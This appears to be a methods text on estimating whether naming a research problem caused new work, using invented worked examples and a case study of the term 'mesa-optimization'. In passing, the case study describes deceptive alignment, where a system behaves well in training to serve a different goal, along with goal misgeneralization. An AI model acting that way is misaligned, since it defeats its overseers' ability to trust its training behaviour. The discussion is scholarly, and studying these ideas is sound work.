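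Embeddings work similarly, but they typically use a few hundred numbers that don't correspond to particular words. The analyst trains one set on the texts from each period. Each set has its own arbitrary axes, so the analyst rotates one to match the other as closely as possible, using words whose meanings have probably stayed the same. A low cosine between a term's two lists of numbers then suggests that its use has changed. Another approach avoids the rotation by counting how many of the term's twenty nearest words are the same in both periods.

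Rare coinages don't occur often enough to train reliable embeddings. The analyst can instead use one existing language model to produce a list of numbers for each occurrence of the term, then compare the averages for the two periods. With either method, some difference will arise by chance. To see how much, the analyst can mix the passages from both periods, split them randomly into two groups, and repeat this a thousand times. If the random groups often differ as much as the real periods do, there is no good evidence of a change. It also helps to run the same comparison on several ordinary terms of similar frequency, because a general change in writing style would affect them too.

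A real difference between the periods may come from new authors entering the field rather than from anyone changing how they use the word. In this invented case, theorists and engineers prefer different senses of "scheming".

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorists' papers using the older sense | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Engineers' papers using the older sense | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| All papers using the older sense | 76 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

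Overall use of the older sense falls from 76 percent to 34 percent between 2023 and 2025, but stays at 90 percent among theorists and 20 percent among engineers. The whole change comes from the growing share of engineers. Weighting the 2025 papers to match the 2023 mix of authors gives (0.8 × 90) + (0.2 × 20) = 76 percent, the same as in 2023. If the weighted figure had also fallen, some of the change would have happened within the groups.

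The analyst has to define the groups of authors without looking at how they use the term, perhaps by where they had published before. A stricter check is to follow only authors who used the term in both periods, but there may be very few such authors for a recent term, and those who keep using it may be unusually attached to its first meaning. The analyst should code the senses by hand and count them separately, whether these authors changed their usage or newcomers brought a different sense.

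## Estimating whether a name led to new work

Counts, citations and co-word maps can show that researchers took up a name, but not what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so the analyst has to estimate it, for example from the topic's own past or the growth of similar topics.

### Two accounts of what a name does

On one account, naming a problem makes it easier to notice and work on. People who run into an unnamed problem can't easily search for each other's work, and they have no short way to tell a reviewer why it matters. A founding document may also supply a definition, a list of open questions, and an example that others can turn into an experiment. Researchers who would have worked on something else then take up the problem.

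On the other account, the name labels work already under way. Several groups are studying the same problem under different names, someone proposes a good term, and they all adopt it. The shared term can make the papers easier to find, but the research would have happened anyway.

A single name can do both, in different proportions. The two accounts predict different patterns in the evidence.

| Evidence | If the name led to new research | If the name relabelled existing research |
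|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend, counting all names | Slow growth, then faster growth after the naming | Much the same growth before and after |
| Authors' previous topics | Many authors come from other topics | Most authors already worked on the problem |
| Methods | New tests based on the founding document | The same methods, with new wording in the introduction |
| Citation roles | Many papers address the problem or reuse the document's test | Mostly background mentions |

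Each pattern has other possible causes. Authors may move from other topics because a funder offered money. A researcher who has worked on the problem for years may run a new kind of experiment because of the name. A name could also reduce research, perhaps by tying a broad problem to one group's narrow definition, so an estimate of its effect can be negative.

### From 50 papers to 15

Suppose someone names a problem at the end of 2020, and the number of papers using the name rises from 0 that year to 50 in 2025. A search for every name the problem has had finds 20 papers from 2020 and 60 from 2025. The yearly number of papers on the problem therefore rose by 40, and some of that increase would have happened without the name.

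An *interrupted time series* estimates how much new work a name led to by extending the topic's trend from before the name was introduced. Suppose the idea appeared in 14, 16, 18 and 20 papers in the four years to 2020. At that rate of 2 more papers a year, it would have reached 30 in 2025. If the actual figure is 60, the estimate is 30 extra papers. This assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at about the same time, which is hard to believe in AI research because the whole literature has grown so fast.

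*Difference-in-differences* deals with general growth by using comparable topics that received no new name. Suppose that a group of such topics, taken together, also rose from 14 papers to 20 by 2020, and then to 45 in 2025. The estimate is the named topic's growth minus the comparison topics' growth:

(60 − 20) − (45 − 20) = 40 − 25 = 15

| Basis for the estimate | Papers expected in 2025 without the name | Extra papers |
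|---|---|---|
| Count of the new term alone | 0 | 50 |
| All names, compared with 2020 | 20 | 40 |
| All names, with the old trend extended | 30 | 30 |
| All names, compared with similar topics | 45 | 15 |

The last row assumes that, without the name, the topic would have grown as much as the comparison topics. This could mean by the same number of papers or by the same percentage, which are equivalent here because both groups started at 20. If the comparison topics had instead grown from 40 papers to 90, their percentage growth would be the same as before, but subtraction would give 40 − 50 = −10. Comparison topics of similar size are therefore the safest choice.

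When no group of topics matches the named one, a *synthetic control* may match it. This is a weighted average of several topics, with weights chosen to follow the named topic as closely as possible before it was named.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 36 |
| Topic B | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 63 |
| Two thirds of A plus one third of B | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 45 |
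| Named topic | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 60 |

The method assumes that weights that fit the past would have kept fitting without the name. With only four early years and small counts, the weights may fit random ups and downs, and a topic that was new when someone named it rarely has a longer record. As a check, the analyst can pretend that each comparison topic received a name in 2020 and calculate its gap in the same way. If the real gap is the largest of 20, a gap ranked that high would occur by chance about 1 time in 20.

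Luck matters a great deal with counts this small. If papers appear independently and at random, the margin of error on the estimate of 15 is about

1.96 × √(60 + 20 + 45 + 20) ≈ 24

The true effect could plausibly be from −9 to 39 papers. Averaging several years on each side of the naming, or studying many coinages together, would narrow this range.

### Three threats to the estimate

People often name a problem because it has started to attract attention. Suppose the earlier counts had been 8, 12, 16 and 20 for the named idea, and 17, 18, 19 and 20 for the comparison topics. The same calculation for those years gives (20 − 8) − (20 − 17) = 9 extra papers before the name existed, when the result should be close to zero. The named topic was already gaining 3 papers a year on the others, and five more years at that rate would produce all 15 extra papers. Even if the earlier trends match, the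 person who coined the name may have seen drafts and talks that would be published a year later.

The name may also affect the comparison topics. Suppose it drew researchers away from them, and they would otherwise have reached 50 papers rather than 45. The named topic would then also have reached 50 without the name, so the name brought it 10 extra papers, not 15. Since the comparison topics lost 5, the field as a whole gained only 5. The estimate can also be too low. If the founding document made neighbouring problems more popular and added 5 papers to the comparison topics, they would have reached only 40 without it, and the name's effect on its own topic was 20. Distant topics avoid this problem but are less likely to have similar trends.

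Finally, language models have changed what AI researchers study. Comparing topics removes this effect only if the topics benefited equally. Splitting the papers can show whether the topics did.

| | Named topic, 2020 | Named topic, 2025 | Comparison topics, 2020 | Comparison topics, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Other papers | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

In this version, all 15 extra papers are about language models, and the rest of the topic grew exactly as fast as the comparison topics. The name may have attracted language-model researchers, or the problem may be easy to test on language models, in which case they would have found it under any name. To separate these explanations, the analyst needs comparison topics that are equally easy to test on language models.

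### Following authors instead of topics

The analyst can also find the year each author first cited the founding document, then measure how much of that author's work before and after that year concerned the problem, under any name. Similar authors who never cited the document serve as a control group. Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors in much the same way to study the effects of language models on writing. The percentages in this invented example are shares of each group's papers.

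| | Two years before | One year before | Year of first citation | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who cite the document | 10% | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| Similar authors who never cite it | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% |

The citing authors' share rose by 20 points and the other authors' share by 6, a difference of 14 points. But 6 of those 14 points had already appeared a year before the first citation, when the citing authors were at 18 percent and the others at 12. This is probably because people cite a document about a problem once they have decided to work on it. Some may also have read the document long before they cited it, so a change before the first citation doesn't settle whether the name led to new work.

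This design leaves out anyone without earlier papers. That is a serious gap, because a name may matter most to students choosing their first topic.

### Deaths as an outside shock

These problems arise because researchers don't name topics at random. A more convincing comparison uses an event that affects one topic but not another for reasons unrelated to the research. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) used the deaths of famous scientists as such events.

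1. From a list of 12,935 leading life scientists, they took the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.
2. They collected the articles from each scientist's last five years on which he or she was the last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. Each article and the ones most similar to it in subject formed a subfield. The measure of similarity used titles, abstracts and subject keywords, but ignored citations and shared authors. This produced 3,076 subfields.
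3. For comparison, they looked for articles in the same journal and year by leading scientists who were still alive. The scientists had to be within five years of the same age, and the articles had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. This produced 31,142 comparison subfields.
4. They removed any comparison article that was related to the dead scientist's article, so that the death was less likely to affect the comparison.
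5. They checked that the two groups had followed similar trends up to the death.

Their model predicts the number of articles in a subfield each year as

exp(β₁ × after + β₂ × after × lost a star + adjustments for the subfield, its age and the calendar year)

"After" is 1 in the years following the death and 0 before, and "lost a star" is 1 for subfields whose leading scientist died. Each comparison subfield uses the date of the death in the subfield it is matched to. β₂ is the difference-in-differences estimate, and it measures a percentage change because of the exponential.

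After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield and other researchers published more. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 percent, equivalent to a β₂ of about 0.08. Many of the new articles came from people outside the subfield, drew on different earlier research, and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

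The comparison isn't perfect, since about half of the scientists died after a long illness and their colleagues may have begun to adjust beforehand. It is still much stronger than anything available for an alignment term. An effect of 8.6 percent on a topic with 45 papers a year is about 4 papers, which is far too few to detect in one topic with a margin of error of 24, so a study would need to combine many topics.

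Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure in a field. Outsiders might avoid a concept for the same reason if it is closely identified with the group that named it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Alignment research has few shocks of this kind. One possible substitute is simultaneous discovery, where two groups independently describe similar problems at about the same time but only one names its problem. Such pairs are probably too rare to support a general estimate.

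### A randomised trial

Researchers can sometimes create the shock themselves. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, had doctoral students write 43 encyclopedia articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover. In January 2015 they published a random half and held back the rest. They then used cosine similarity to compare the wording of later scientific papers with each article. According to Zastrow (2017), the papers came from 50 of Elsevier's highest-impact chemistry journals.

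| Articles | Similarity before | Similarity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published on Wikipedia | 0.2188 | 0.2180 | −0.0008 |
| Held back | 0.2237 | 0.2196 | −0.0041 |

The changes differ by 0.0033, an effect Thompson and Hanley describe as about one in every 300 words in related journal articles. Similarity fell in both groups because the language of chemistry was changing, so a study without a control group would have found that the Wikipedia articles had no effect or a slightly negative one.

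They also examined ordinary Wikipedia articles and found that after an article appeared, scientific papers became more similar to it. They didn't treat this as proof of influence, because a breakthrough can produce both a Wikipedia article and a series of follow-up papers. Similarly, a striking experiment could lead one researcher to coin a name and twenty others to run further experiments, even if none of the twenty needed the name.

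The trial measured wording, so it doesn't show whether chemists changed what they researched. The trial also needed a large audience. The chemistry articles had more than 2 million views by February 2017, while the 45 econometrics articles in a second trial had too few readers for that trial to detect a similar effect.

Someone could run a similar trial with alignment problems. An organisation with forty unnamed problems could publish names and descriptions for a random half, then compare the amount of research on each half a few years later. The audience would be small, and the organisation would have to hold back twenty descriptions that might be useful.

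### Discursive influence

A document's effect can also be estimated by modelling how the language of a field would differ without it. Gerow, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring discursive influence across scholarship*, developed a way to do this with a *dynamic topic model*. Each topic in the model is a set of word probabilities that changes over time:

topic in the next period = topic now + push from current documents + random change

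A document pushes a topic towards its own wording. If the topic later moves in that direction, the document gets a high influence score for it. Its overall influence is the average of its scores, weighted by how much of the document belongs to each topic:

I = Σ θₖ × ℓₖ

Here θₖ is the share of the document about topic k, and ℓₖ is the document's influence on that topic. If a document is 70 percent about a topic on which its influence is 0.5, and 30 percent about one on which its influence is 0.1, its overall influence is 0.38. The model also estimates how much of the influence comes from the author, institution and journal, since a famous name can help a document spread.

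To estimate a document's contribution at a later date, Gerow and colleagues subtract the effect of its words from the topic and measure how far the two versions differ:

contribution = Σ p × ln(p/q)

For each word, p is its probability in the actual topic and q is its probability in the version without the document. Suppose "drift" makes up 20 percent of a topic's words with the document and 10 percent without it. If we treat all the other words as a single word, the document's contribution is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.04. A contribution of 0 would mean that removing the document did not change the topic's word probabilities.

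The model's estimates of influence correlated only moderately with citations across 251,382 physics abstracts (0.32) and weakly across 428,034 full-text articles from JSTOR (below 0.17). The measure can therefore detect some influence that citations miss. For example, a 1947 paper by Philip Wallace described the structure of graphene long before anyone could isolate the material. It received few citations until 2004, but its estimated contribution to the language of materials research had already jumped in 2001.

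The measure also misses influence that doesn't spread through wording. A paper on marking turtles so that biologists can recognize them later was highly cited but scored among the least influential 1 percent of documents in JSTOR. Datasets and critiques tend to score low too. Of the comments and replies in the physics collection, 54 percent had many citations but low influence scores. An alignment benchmark, or a paper that refuted a popular claim, might get a similar result.

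A more serious problem is that the measure can't distinguish new research from existing research under a new name. If everyone who studies a failure switches to a new name for it, the topic's wording changes and the document that introduced the name appears influential, even if the experiments are the same. The simulation doesn't correct for this. It removes one document's words but leaves every other document unchanged, so it can't show whether someone else would have introduced the same idea a year later. Gerow and colleagues also discarded infrequent words, which could remove a rare coinage altogether.

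### The case of mesa-optimization

Mesa-optimization is a good case to examine because Hubinger and colleagues described the earlier names and research themselves. Their 2019 paper was partly meant to replace the earlier term "optimization daemons", which they considered misleading because it came from debates about humans and evolution and made the systems sound like people. The search list should therefore include the old name too.

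Machine-learning researchers were already studying networks that learn to optimize, under the name *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. Hubinger and colleagues cite Andrychowicz and others and Duan and others, who showed that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. Wang and others had trained a network that coped with very varied environments without retraining, and argued that it must have its own internal learning procedure. Hubinger and colleagues thought meta-learning research came closest to producing mesa-optimizers. Because meta-learning was well established by 2019, its later growth is poor evidence that the new name had an effect.

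The more original part of the paper was about what happens when training produces an optimizer that nobody asked for, with an objective that nobody specified. Its example was an imagined agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might skilfully navigate to the red objects. Two years later, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey reported a very similar test, the one with the misplaced coin. Their team later cited the 2019 paper, which may well have made the experiment more likely, but gave the failure other names. The best candidate for new research inspired by the paper therefore adds little to a count of the term it coined.

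Seven later papers give some idea of how people have used the concept. An arXiv search for "mesa-optimization learned optimizer inner alignment" found two of them, the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) and a governance proposal, *Institutional AI* (2026). *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) is written for machine-learning researchers and covers closely related risks. The other four are papers on goal misgeneralization or reviews of AI safety that discuss the concept. The only 2025 paper in the set is a literature review, because the search found none from that year. The sample is not random, and only one reader coded it.

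| Paper | Year | Use of the concept | Closest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | 2020 | Call the mesa-optimizer important for long-term research | Background |
| Langosco and colleagues | 2022 | Test a related failure without claiming to show mesa-optimization | Background to an experiment |
| Shah and colleagues | 2022 | Drop the requirement for a search process inside the model | Definition, with changes |
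| *Large Language Model Alignment* | 2023 | Takes its definitions from Hubinger and colleagues | Definition |
| Ngo and colleagues | 2024 | Discuss "internally-represented goals" and don't use "mesa" in the main text | None for this term |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | 2025 | Discusses the concept in a literature review | Background |
| *Institutional AI* | 2026 | Explains why capable systems are likely to contain mesa-optimizers | Definition and background |

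Four of the seven papers mainly explain or mention the concept. The two experimental papers, by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, study behaviour instead of looking for an optimizer inside the network. Because the search favoured papers that define terms, this pattern can't show that the name made a worry more visible without producing much direct research on it. The search would probably miss an experimental paper that uses the name without mentioning inner alignment, such as one on how language models learn from examples in a prompt.

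*Institutional AI* also argues that several pressures make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. This is a stronger claim than the one in the founding document, where Hubinger and colleagues said only that some systems might exhibit it and that the conditions were very poorly understood. Repeated explanations can make an idea seem better established even if the evidence hasn't changed.

The paper by Ngo and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide whether research belongs to the concept of mesa-optimization. They describe systems that predict the outcomes of their actions and consistently choose actions that lead to a favoured set of outcomes. This description resembles mesa-optimization but includes networks that represent their goals only implicitly, while Hubinger and colleagues require an explicit objective. Ngo and colleagues also discuss *deceptive alignment*, in which a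 system behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. In their main text, they credit the term to a 2022 work by Steinhardt, although it is the title of a section in Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper. An analyst would also need to search the paper's extensive endnotes before recording a hidden citation.

Ngo and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on learned planning, including one from 2018 which found representations that help a system plan its route. The name was introduced in June 2019, so it can't have led to that work.

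A proper difference-in-differences estimate would need comparison topics that alignment researchers were already studying in 2019 and that received no new name. Safe exploration is one candidate, but it would be a poor match if language models made learned optimization easier to study but not exploration. Goal misgeneralization would be a worse choice, because the mesa-optimization paper probably influenced it. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate. The evidence so far fits a mixed account in which the name replaced an older one, gave alignment researchers a shared vocabulary and perhaps prompted one line of experiments, while research on meta-learning continued for unrelated reasons.

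### Interviews and research proposals

Interviews can recover influences that are missing from reference lists. Hubinger and colleagues thank thirteen people for feedback on earlier versions of their 2019 paper, including Rohin Shah, who later led one of the two 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization. Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2019 paper, later led the paper that formally defined reward hacking. Both knew the idea before it was published, so a comparison of their work before and after they learned of it should not use their first citation as the dividing date. Only they can explain how much the idea affected their choice of topic.

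If the interviewer begins by asking whether the mesa-optimization paper was influential, a polite author will probably agree. It is better to ask first how the project began, what else the author was considering and what would have happened if the first experiment had failed, and to mention the name only if the author hasn't already. Old emails, meeting notes and drafts can then confirm the dates. People are likely to remember events more clearly than their reasons, so "I read it at a workshop in March" is stronger evidence than "I would never have done this otherwise".

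Suppose an analyst interviews authors about 40 of the 60 papers in the earlier example, and for 12 papers they say they would have worked on something else without the name. Scaling this up gives 18 of the 60 papers, close to the estimate of 15. The agreement would be encouraging, since memory and publication counts have different errors. If the interviewees gave that answer for 36 papers, the analyst should suspect either flattery or badly chosen comparison topics. Interviews with published authors also miss people who left another problem to work on this one and never finished.

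Research proposals are useful evidence because they record what researchers planned before they knew the results. If a proposal from 2018 describes an experiment that appeared in 2021 under a name coined in 2019, the name didn't cause the experiment. But if a first draft proposes a general study of robustness, and a second draft, written after the researcher read the document that introduced the name, adds a test from that document, the name or the argument behind it probably changed the plan.

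Rejected proposals are especially useful because they show what people wanted to study but couldn't. A funder might receive ten proposals on a problem before it had a name and ten afterwards, but approve two of the first group and seven of the second. The name would then have changed which research received money without changing how many people wanted to do it. To test this, the analyst would need to compare proposals of similar quality and check that the funder's budget hadn't grown.

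Applicants also adopt their funders' vocabulary. If a funder announces a programme on "mesa-optimization", the term will appear in nearly every application, including those for projects the applicants had planned for years. The analyst should therefore ignore the title and opening paragraph, and compare the proposed experiments, budget and staff with those in the same applicant's earlier proposals.
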